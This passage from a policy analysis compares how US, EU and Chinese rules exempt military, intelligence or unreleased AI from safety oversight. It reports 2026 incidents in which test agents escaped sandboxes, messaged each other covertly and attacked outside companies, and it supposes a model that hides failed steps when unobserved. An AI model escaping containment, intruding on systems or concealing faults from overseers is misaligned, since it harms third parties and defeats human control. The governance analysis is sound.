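A second document could restore much of what NSPM-11 removed. Within 90 days, OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems had to issue a policy for governing AI in these systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy should be as consistent as possible with the rules for other government systems, such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". Officials who took that instruction seriously could hold an intelligence agency to something close to the seven practices that the VA has to follow, but the qualifier would also let them leave out most of those practices.

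The committee's membership suggests who would decide what is appropriate. Under NSPM-12, its four members represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. These officials know the systems well, but most work for the agencies that the policy would bind.

NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". The policy and the annex were both due by 3 September 2026, but it is not clear whether officials met that deadline. NSPM-11 doesn't require them to publish the policy, and the annex is classified, so the lack of a public copy would not show that either was late. An update of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons was due by the same date.

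Four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the American privacy group EPIC argued that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little guidance on how to protect them, and that nothing in it replaces the old framework. EPIC also objected to its references to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional and privacy rights too.

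EPIC is right that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of the framework. The memorandum only orders a new governance policy within three months, and agencies lost the old guidance on the day of signing. But EPIC's response doesn't discuss that order, which is the best evidence against its claim that the guardrails are simply gone. The objection about citizens is legally weaker, because NSPM-11 separately requires agencies to respect constitutional protections, without limiting these to citizens, and a memorandum can't take away rights that a statute or the Constitution gives.

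In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave separate and more favourable assessments of NSPM-11. Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, found "more continuity than change" in it and approved of its emphasis on a human chain of command, which he said was consistent with the Biden memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that NSPM-11 requires speed and safeguards together. In his reading, a system has to be secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong".

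Horowitz seriously doubted that any of this would happen. He wrote that the memorandum's main problem was credibility, because the White House had shown little willingness to accept limits on its power, and a system that relies on human accountability needs officials who respect checks and balances.

The two sides disagree less about the text than they seem to. EPIC looked for specific duties, such as a list of banned uses, and found few, while Nguyen and Horowitz looked for principles and found that most of the familiar ones had survived. For a misaligned model, the specific duties matter more, because a principle that AI must be controllable helps only if somebody has to test for control, record the result and stop using a system that fails. OMB requires all three for a high-impact system at the VA. NSPM-11 requires the testing but leaves the rest to documents that the public may never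 see.

### Ending contracts with companies

NSPM-11 has a stronger means of enforcement against companies than against agencies. Security agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can do so for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no failure. The rule also covers subcontractors, so it could apply to an AI developer whose model reaches an agency through another company's cloud.

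An agency head can make an exception that lets the agency keep using a supplier that has broken the policy, if the relationship is necessary for national security. The exception can last up to a year, during which the agency must reduce the risks and increase its oversight. The agency head must report the exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. These conditions resemble those that OMB sets for waiving a safety practice, but the exception doesn't lift any safety requirement on the AI itself.

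Most commentary has connected the termination rule with the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, but the rule's wording is broader. The pillars include assurance, so a company that repeatedly supplied models its customers couldn't control could also lose its contracts. It is unclear whether agencies would use the rule this way, since they would first have to detect the problem and then give up a model their staff relied on.

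### When a developer finds a dangerous fault

The assurance pillar also limits what a company can do to a model after delivering it. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that personnel depend on for their missions.

The sentence is slightly ambiguous. The words about knowledge and approval might apply only to modifying a system, in which case a company could never have the ability to disable one, even with permission. Nguyen reads them as also applying to disabling and degrading, which seems more sensible. On either reading, agencies would break the rule by accepting a hidden off switch, even if the company never used it, because the rule concerns what a company is able to do.

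Suppose a developer discovers, three months after delivering a model, that it hides failed steps in its work when it infers that nobody is checking. The developer can withdraw the model from its hospital customers that afternoon, restrict what it does, or send out a retrained version. For a military customer, these responses would count as disabling, degrading and materially modifying the system, so the developer would have to tell the government and wait for approval.

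NSPM-11 has no emergency exception. It doesn't name an official to receive a developer's warning, set a deadline for the agency to answer, or require the agency to stop using the model while it decides. A developer that went ahead without approval might breach its contract. A single incident would probably not count as a repeated pattern of conduct, but a developer that did this several times could lose its contracts across the security agencies.

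The rule could also affect routine decisions, such as an AI company retiring an old model after releasing a better one. If a mission depended on the old model, retiring it would "prevent use" of it. The military might therefore keep running a version that the company had withdrawn everywhere else because of its faults.

How much the rule changes in practice depends on where the model runs. A developer couldn't remotely switch off a model in Microsoft's isolated Secret and Top Secret clouds even without the rule. The rule matters more when an agency connects to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer would normally control every copy. A contract could forbid the developer from using that control but wouldn't remove it, so the agency would probably need its own copy to meet the rule literally.

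There are good reasons for the rule. If a company could switch off a system during a military operation, the company or a hacker in its network could put soldiers' lives at risk. Requiring approval also lets the agency check the developer's work by testing updates first, since they can introduce faults as well as fix them. If a developer changed a model without telling anyone, the agency's earlier tests would be much less useful.

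The rule also doesn't prevent a developer from reporting a fault. An agency that met the requirement for controllability could shut the system down itself within minutes of a warning. But the agency may not have the expertise to judge the warning, and it will have strong reasons to keep the system running during an operation. The developer understands the fault but can't act on it, and staff without security clearance may be unable to see how the model has behaved on classified work.

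A well-drafted contract could solve much of this. NSPM-11 lets agencies apply the rule through "contractual clauses or other means", so an agency and a developer could agree in advance that certain faults justify an immediate return to an earlier version. The government would then have known about and approved the change beforehand. The contract could also name an official who must answer a warning within, say, four hours. NSPM-11 doesn't require such terms, so a developer would have to negotiate them with a customer under orders to adopt new models quickly.

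Warnings from security agencies may not reliably reach AI developers either. NSPM-11 orders the agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, which may include sharing threat intelligence and joint exercises to find weaknesses in models. The partnerships are mainly meant to protect American models from theft and copying. The memorandum would not require an agency that discovered a misaligned model to tell its developer.

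### California's law on frontier developers

The federal memoranda bind agencies and affect developers only through contracts. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers directly. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large frontier developers to also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers developers based on the computing power used to train their models, so selling to the Pentagon doesn't exempt a company.

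California's SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's published plan therefore doesn't have to address what might happen when the military lawfully uses its model as a weapon. The risk that the same model might escape its developer's control during training would still count, because it doesn't come from federal activity.

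Developers may also remove information from their published documents to protect national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. This leaves more of a record than the federal exclusions do, because readers can see that something is missing.

The remaining provision, which could matter more for misaligned AI, says that SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. NSPM-11's rule on modifying systems wouldn't create such a conflict by itself, because a developer can report an incident to California without modifying the model. But if the contract also required the developer to keep faults in the military's version secret, the developer could argue that the state's reporting duty didn't cover those faults. The agency and the developer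 would have created that exemption by contract, and California might not know about it.

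## What do China's generative AI rules leave out?

China's main rules on generative AI contain no national-security exemption. They cover only services offered to the public, so they leave out most military and intelligence systems, along with any other AI the public can't use.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with six other national bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 2 sets their scope in three paragraphs, according to the English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The first applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The second gives precedence to any separate state rules on news, film and the arts. The third excludes companies,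 industry associations, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public".

The third paragraph's list of excluded bodies doesn't mention ministries, the police or the armed forces. The list is open-ended, so a lawyer could argue that it includes them, but they hardly need that exclusion because the first paragraph applies the Measures only to services provided to the public. An army unit that uses a model to plan supply routes, for example, isn't providing such a service.

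By the same reasoning, the Measures would cover a ministry that put a chatbot on its website for citizens. Article 22 defines providers as "organizations and individuals" and makes no exception for the state. That does not mean the CAC would enforce the Measures against a ministry.

The Measures treat national security as something to protect. Article 1 lists it among their aims, and Article 4 forbids content that endangers it.

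### How much further the draft reached

The CAC's April 2023 draft had no exclusion paragraph. As translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, it applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and to the provision of services to the public. That wording would cover a laboratory experiment that nobody intended to release.

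Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, called this common translation misleading. They read the draft as applying only to people who developed or used such products and also served the public with them. This seems the better reading, because the Chinese original puts both conditions in a single clause. The draft therefore probably never covered a purely internal model. But it mentioned research and development, which left a company building a public product unsure when its duties began.

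In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), the lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) wrote that the CAC added the exclusion after public comments. They expected it to make compliance much easier during model development and to reassure companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own work.

The final text also relaxed several duties on public services:

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 Measures |
|---|---|---|
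| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Forbidden output | Providers must prevent repeats within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
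| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None of its own, though regulators can use other laws or suspend a service |

### From the laboratory to the public

Suppose a Chinese company trains a frontier model that only its researchers use for the first six months. Its engineers then use it to write the company's software. Next, the company installs a copy on a closed network at a military research institute, and finally it releases a public chatbot. Under Article 2, the Measures would begin to apply only when the company released the chatbot.

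At that point, some of the duties would also cover how the model was developed. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful sources of training data, and Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label data during development. A company that plans a public release therefore has good reason to keep records from the start, while a company that builds only for the military has no such reason under the Measures.

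Companies' internal use of AI can be extensive. Tuya Smart, a Chinese cloud company, has given its whole workforce "digital employees" based on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. Tuya's security chief said that AI wrote 70 percent of the company's code in 2025. If the agents serve only Tuya's own staff, Article 2 appears not to cover them.

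The exclusion clearly covers a company that uses AI internally, but it is less clear whether it covers a vendor that supplies AI to selected customers. Sun and Zeng asked whether "the public" in the draft included a service licensed to one private company, a service open only to certain public institutions, or a model that anyone could download. The final Measures don't define the term either.

Chinese developers increasingly release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A military unit could download the weights and run the model on its own computers without the developer ever knowing. Even if the developer had the model assessed for use in a public chatbot, the Measures would not require the unit to repeat the tests after retraining the model for its own work.

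### What the release checks test for

Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators seem to apply this requirement widely. By 30 June 2025, the CAC had registered 439 generative AI services, and local regulators had recorded another 233 applications that used registered models, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

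TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the details of the assessment in *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024) ("Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services"). A provider can assess itself or hire an outside body. It must test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of sampled questions that it should answer.

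A national standard replaced much of this guidance in November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90 percent threshold, as the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) shows. Eight of the risks concern forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations and seven concern individual rights. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

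The 31 risks do not include a model deceiving its operators or resisting their control. The tests check a model's answers to questions, so a misaligned model could pass all of them and still hide failed steps when it later worked as an agent. It might pass easily, since the acceptable answers are fairly predictable.

Some of the standard's other requirements would help more. Providers must regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. These inspections might also reveal other concealed behaviour, although a model can learn to conceal things without a trigger. Providers must also monitor models in service and have a procedure for reassessing them after major updates.

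TC260's 2024 document came closer to naming misalignment when it told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. But the warning was in section 4, and the required assessment covered only sections 5 to 8, so nobody had to test for these abilities. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat the warning among its requirements.

Penalties across China have likewise mainly concerned content and failure to register, according to *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, Mondaq's overview of AI governance developments in 2025. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

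### Which other rules reach non-public AI?

The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to data handling whether or not anyone offers a service to the public, so a company training an unreleased model must follow it. China's National Data Administration repeated the point in draft guidance on data for AI training and use, which IT之家 reproduced in *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制，支持和鼓励为数据付费*.

Under Article 53 of the same law, work with data that involves state secrets must also follow the secrecy laws. Article 54 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. Someone is therefore still responsible for security, but these provisions concern leaks and attacks. They don't require anyone to test whether a model pursues its own aims.

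Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article commits the state to supporting AI development while improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but sets no specific test for developers.

Incident-reporting rules cover a little more. Under CAC rules from September 2025, most network operators must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator within four hours. Critical infrastructure operators and central state bodies are not subject to the four-hour deadline, according to Mondaq. If an unreleased model broke out of its test environment and damaged a company's network, the company would probably have to report the damage, but it might not have to report an attempted breakout that its researchers caught.

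Ethics review is the most promising check on unreleased models, because it can begin during research. In August 2025, the industry ministry and other departments proposed requiring a second review by outside experts for certain AI projects, including research on highly autonomous decision-making systems. By May 2026, the authorities had issued ethics-review guidelines that call for AI models to be robust, controllable, transparent and accountable, according to Xinhua. In August, a vice minister said that several cities were starting to carry out AI ethics reviews (Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026)). An expert review could reveal more if the experts tested the model than if they only read a description of it.

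Chinese regulators have also begun to address the loss of human control. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which they define as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)). The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. These aims are much closer to the problem of misaligned AI than the 31 content risks are. But guidelines are weaker than binding rules, and a mandatory safety standard for agents was still being drafted in September.

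Export controls proposed on 16 October 2026 depend partly on what a model can do. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI with powerful cyber abilities, including escaping from test environments and copying itself. The ban would also cover frontier agents used in the military or in core government work. Other frontier models would need a licence if they met any of several criteria, such as training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

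The commerce ministry said that one aim of its proposed export restrictions was to keep AI under human control (etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下*). To know whether it could export a model, a company would have to test whether the model could escape from a test environment, and those tests might produce useful safety evidence. But the rule would not restrict a dangerous model that stayed in China, including one used by the armed forces.

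The public-service test may also become less important. On 3 November 2026, an official at China's planning agency said it was speeding up legislation to supervise AI throughout its life cycle, starting with development (Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*). If the legislation covers models before release, it could fill the largest gap in the Interim Measures. The official mentioned no military exemption, but such an announcement would be unlikely to settle whether there will be one.

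None of these measures lets outsiders check how the armed forces test their own models. The Central Military Commission may well have rules for such testing, since the army has reason to want weapons it can control, but any such rules would probably be secret.

The EU and US exemptions apply to security work, while China's applies to AI that is kept from the public. The EU exemption covers both armies and contractors, and it ends when anyone uses the system for anything else. The main US exclusion covers federal agencies and ends when one of them uses the model in an ordinary system. China's Measures exempt both companies and state bodies until they offer a service to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore keep a frontier model outside the Measures without a military customer, but an army that opened a recruitment chatbot to the public could bring that chatbot under them. An intelligence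 agency that built a model solely for its own analysts could stay outside all three sets of rules for as long as it used the model.

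## Why do governments want these exemptions?

European and American officials have defended security exemptions with five main arguments: security is the state's own business, disclosure helps enemies, urgent operations can't wait, armed forces already test their systems, and restraint lets rivals get ahead. (China's Interim Measures contain no security exemption.) Several of the five are much better arguments for secrecy or speed than for having no outside check.

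### Who should decide about security?

In Europe, the first argument is mostly about whether the EU or national governments should make the rules. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and voters hold national ministers responsible when an intelligence service fails to stop an attack. Those ministers would still take the blame if a European regulator shared control of the service's software.

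At a November 2022 meeting, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Eight other governments, including Italy, Sweden and Finland, later backed France.

In the United States, the argument for exemptions concerns the executive. In NSPM-11, the White House describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. An outside body that could veto a military system would interrupt that chain.

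But a government's right to make its own rules doesn't justify having no rules. A member state that rejects European supervision can pass its own law and appoint its own inspector, though the AI Act's exclusion doesn't require it to. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured, because in most cases oversight starts only after a violation and the people affected are often in no position to complain. They were discussing surveillance, but van Brakel's objection is even stronger for a misaligned model, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can complain about it.

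In the United States, Congress also makes rules for the armed forces. According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University, committees in both chambers wrote AI provisions into their defence bills for fiscal year 2026. These direct the Defense Department to develop AI governance frameworks and set up teams to oversee and assess models.

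Van Brakel's reply therefore refutes the claim that security agencies should answer only to themselves, but not the claim that the EU should not regulate them. A French minister could accept everything van Brakel said and still prefer to have French agencies overseen by a French inspector rather than a European one.

### Does secrecy rule out a reviewer?

An adversary who knew which model an army relied on could study it for weaknesses or design inputs to fool it. The army's test results would be even more useful, because they would show when the system fails.

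In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cheverton (2025) accepts that registers could easily leave out AI models built specifically for defence. But Cheverton, who spent fifteen years at Britain's Ministry of Defence, warns that registering the commercial or open-source models they are built on could still create a security risk if hostile actors gained access.

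These are good reasons not to publish, but a reviewer with a security clearance can read test results without publishing them. Among the usual checks in AI rules, only the requirements to publish safety plans and inventories involve public disclosure. An agency can test a model, open its records to an auditor and report incidents through classified channels.

Governments already rely on people to check and test classified work. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks lists those who check classified policy on the public's behalf: Congress, the courts, executive-branch lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility under a US executive order for setting up a classified process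 for testing AI. The last two are mainly civilian bodies, so classified testing evidently isn't limited to military and intelligence agencies.

Defenders of the exemptions can argue that every extra person with access might leak secrets or work for a foreign intelligence service. That risk justifies having few reviewers and vetting them carefully, but not eliminating review altogether.

A more serious problem is that a cleared reviewer may not understand what they are reviewing. Deeks calls the combination of opaque AI and secret programmes a "double black box", according to Patel's (2025) review of her book. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI tools shift power from agency lawyers to engineers, which makes legal compliance harder to enforce. An inspector general with clearance but no technical staff would mostly be reading the engineers' account of the model. Giving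 reviewers clearance addresses the secrecy argument, but they also need the skill to examine the model and enough independence to report bad news.

Secrecy is a better argument against sharing incident reports with outsiders. A warning to hospitals that a model hides failed steps might reveal how an intelligence agency had been using it. The agency could often describe the fault without describing the mission, but this might be impossible if the fault appeared only in one secret task.

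### Can urgent operations wait for approval?

A cyberattack can spread in minutes, and if an enemy learns to jam a drone unit's signals, the unit may need new software before its next flight. People could die if a civilian official took three weeks to approve the update. Civilian rules rarely count that kind of delay as a safety risk.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has extended this argument from emergencies to everyday work. Under an AI strategy he signed in January, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, plans to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told staff to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

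He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" may refer to AI alignment, but it could equally mean agreement between the department's offices, since the surrounding passage is about the speed of adoption. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, which could mean making tests faster or doing fewer of them. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth calling barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks", which fits either reading.

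Most of the decisions that AI rules govern aren't urgent. An army usually chooses a model, tests it and assesses its risks long before a battle, and one set of tests can support many operations. A rule could let a commander act first and report afterwards in an emergency.

Hegseth's own strategy includes something close to a waiver system, a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its reasons, set an end date for each waiver or inform anyone outside the department. But if the department can bring obstacles to a board every month, it could presumably also submit many of its models to a reviewer.

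In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia called the desire for a strategic edge understandable. But he said the Pentagon was deploying models without the rigorous testing and trial periods of earlier administrations, and that this haste could undermine national security. Having to withdraw a faulty system halfway through an operation also loses time.

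The 30-day target is harder to reconcile with outside review. If developers release new versions every few weeks, fully testing each one could leave the military permanently a version or two behind. Lighter tests for small updates would help, though someone would still have to judge which updates are small. The delay is a real problem and matters when deciding how much testing to require, but it isn't a reason to remove outside review altogether.

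### Do the armed forces already check their own systems?

Armed forces have missile ranges and classified data on how an enemy jams radar, which civilian regulators lack. They also have their own testers and lawyers, and experience that regulators mostly lack in judging what error rate is acceptable when the alternative is a less accurate weapon. Cheverton points out that the law of armed conflict, not domestic legislation, governs AI in military operations. She also reports that NATO has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI, although it cannot enforce one. The White House wants a dedicated AI test range for national-security uses, if Congress funds it.

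The appeal to international law is probably the best of the five arguments, at least for weapons, but it is less convincing for everything else an army does. When the EU was negotiating the AI Act, ECNL asked whether the appeal also covered activities that need no lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The recital in the final text extends it to all military AI, but the law of armed conflict has few rules that help assess a model that schedules deliveries. Its rules on weapons and targets don't require anyone to find out whether a model hides its mistakes from its operators.

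Critics also doubt that agencies will hold themselves to the same standard. In Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, two participants in a 2023 Senate forum warned that separate rules for security agencies would probably protect people less. They cited the Department of Homeland Security, whose inspector general found in 2017 that the department had not measured whether five pilot programmes for monitoring social media worked. The finding shows that internal oversight has some value, but it came after the programmes had begun, and the fault was elementary. The critics wanted the same baseline rules for every agency, with narrow, public modifications where security strictly required them.

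Their examples come from domestic surveillance, and weapons testing is probably more rigorous. Even so, internal rules can change quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) concludes that the memorandum NSPM-11 discarded several layers of pre-deployment review and rests on the assumption that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, saw the same memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious administration. The two readings are compatible because the article compares the memorandum with President Biden's rules, while Klare compares it with President Trump's earlier policy.

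Hegseth's board can also waive any testing the department requires of itself, but not testing that Congress requires by law. The argument that relies on existing checks therefore holds only while those checks are in force, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are.

### Would restraint let rivals get ahead?

Supporters of these exemptions argue that if one country tests its AI for six months while its enemy deploys a similar system after one month, the careful country may lose a war and, with it, its safety rules. The White House claims that America's competitors already use military AI with little regard for human oversight. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink told leaders to "dismantle barriers" and called success essential to dominance in air and space. France made a similar argument about commerce in November 2023, warning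 other EU governments that tight limits could drive companies to regions with less concern for fundamental rights.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects three assumptions behind it: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by skipping safety checks would soon disappear. But such a small gap also means that a delay of a few months could put the leader behind. The gap also measures only how good the models are, not how well armies use them.

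His evidence that rules needn't slow developers is weaker for military systems. He cites a pilot programme in which 67 percent of participants found that a US risk-management framework streamlined their processes. That framework was voluntary, and a compulsory test of a targeting system could well take longer.

Abiri's third objection, the most relevant to misaligned AI, is that countries racing for an advantage will deploy highly capable systems that they can't control. An army that deploys a misaligned model may be the first to suffer from it. People who argue from rivalry overlook this when they treat safety testing as a handicap for the careful side. Defenders can fairly respond that one country's caution doesn't stop another from building something dangerous, but that doesn't justify an army leaving its own models untested.

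Civilian safety rules have also probably done little to slow the security agencies. NSPM-11 orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. Small Wars Journal took this as a tacit admission that classification and procurement had left the armed forces behind. The White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents, a phrase that may cover the safeguards in NSM-25. But national security systems were already exempt from the civilian rules, so whether to end the exemption is a separate question from how to speed up procurement.

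### Civilian rules reach military AI anyway

Cheverton wrote her report for defence officials who assume that exemptions insulate them from civilian regulation. She argues that the boundaries of an exemption are "porous" at best, because soldiers and civilians use the same technology from the same suppliers. If a developer changes a general-purpose model to satisfy a civilian regulator, the army that buys the model gets the changes too.

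Civilian law can also affect the military in less obvious ways. A competition authority could break up a major supplier, and privacy or copyright law could limit the data available for training. Restrictions on police surveillance could shrink the market for tools that intelligence agencies also buy, and so raise their price. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University told Besliu that some European companies already sell to both markets.

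Cheverton wants defence standards to match civilian ones as far as possible, and she doesn't conclude that governments should simply widen the exemptions. She recommends that the military adopt civilian tools for risk assessment and safety, partly to save money. In aviation, she notes, this could also bring operational benefits, since military and civilian aircraft may share airspace. She also wants the defence community to take a larger part in writing civilian rules, which could make those rules more practical or just weaker. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored the report, although the Atlantic Council says donors don't determine its conclusions.

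Her argument makes exemptions look less valuable to the agencies that want them. An army that buys commercial models already pays for some civilian compliance, so an equivalent check on its own version would cost it less than full compliance. Writing in Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou calls the AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and security very basic, and argues that excluding security work from them fragments the market.

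However, an army benefits only from the work a developer does before delivery. If the army then retrains the model on classified data or connects it to a weapon, the earlier civilian test results may no longer reflect how the model behaves.

### Which arguments justify an exclusion?

The argument about who should decide supports an exclusion from EU law, provided that national governments make their own rules. It can't justify the exclusion in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum, because that office is part of the executive. The president could apply the same minimum practices to the intelligence agencies without giving any outside body power over them.

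The need for secrecy justifies an exemption from duties to publish. For testing, audits and incident reports, it supports separate rules that are just as strict, with security-cleared reviewers and classified channels. The armed forces' expertise also supports separate, equally strict rules. Officials who say their own checks are just as good should have little objection to a qualified outsider verifying that.

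Urgency supports only a waiver, which should end with the emergency and leave a record for someone to review.

Rivalry with other countries is the only argument that could justify a full exclusion with nothing in its place, because it applies to any restraint. But it would justify far too much, because the same companies build models for hospitals and armies. If competition with China were enough to exempt a military model from testing, it would be enough to exempt a civilian model too. At most, the argument supports waiving a particular rule when an agency can show that the rule is causing a delay that matters.

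## Do rules scoped by purpose miss the risk of misaligned AI?

A government that wants AI models tested for misalignment has to decide which models the rule covers. It can scope the rule by purpose, so that coverage depends on what a system is for or who uses it, as in the security exclusions of the EU AI Act and the Office of Management and Budget's memoranda, or by capability, so that coverage depends on what a model can do or on a proxy such as the computing power used to train it.

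Purpose is a good basis for many AI rules. A model that scores loan applicants can discriminate against them, which it can't do while translating menus, so a rule against unfair lending has to depend on use. The argument that misalignment is different goes like this:

1. Misaligned behaviour comes from how a developer trains a model and from how capable the model is.
2. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they behave alike under any legal label unless someone retrains one of them or gives it different tools or permissions.
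3. A rule that turns on declared purpose can therefore stop covering a model whose risk has not changed.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. The main intrusion began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

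In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also ran its own investigation, with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike.

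The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, and one involved an internal research model. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

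All this happened in tests, when none of the models was working for a customer. OpenAI was never going to give its research model to a hospital, bank or army, so none of them could have declared a purpose for it. The trouble also started well before July. OpenAI traces the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how much it mattered. A rule whose duties began only when a developer sold a system for a stated use would have applied too late to some of these models and never to others.

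It is unclear whether existing European rules cover such events. Both companies briefed the European Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October the EU was investigating them, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it an open question whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the July attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A developer whose incident involved only a model it never meant to sell would have a decent argument for not reporting it, because the duties on models begin when a model goes on the market.

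Even where the duty to report applies, the Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but isn't entirely clear about how serious they have to be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes. According to the article, OpenAI filed no formal report on a more recently discovered incident, known as RubyGems, although the EU's AI Office knew about it.

### Does misaligned behaviour come from training?

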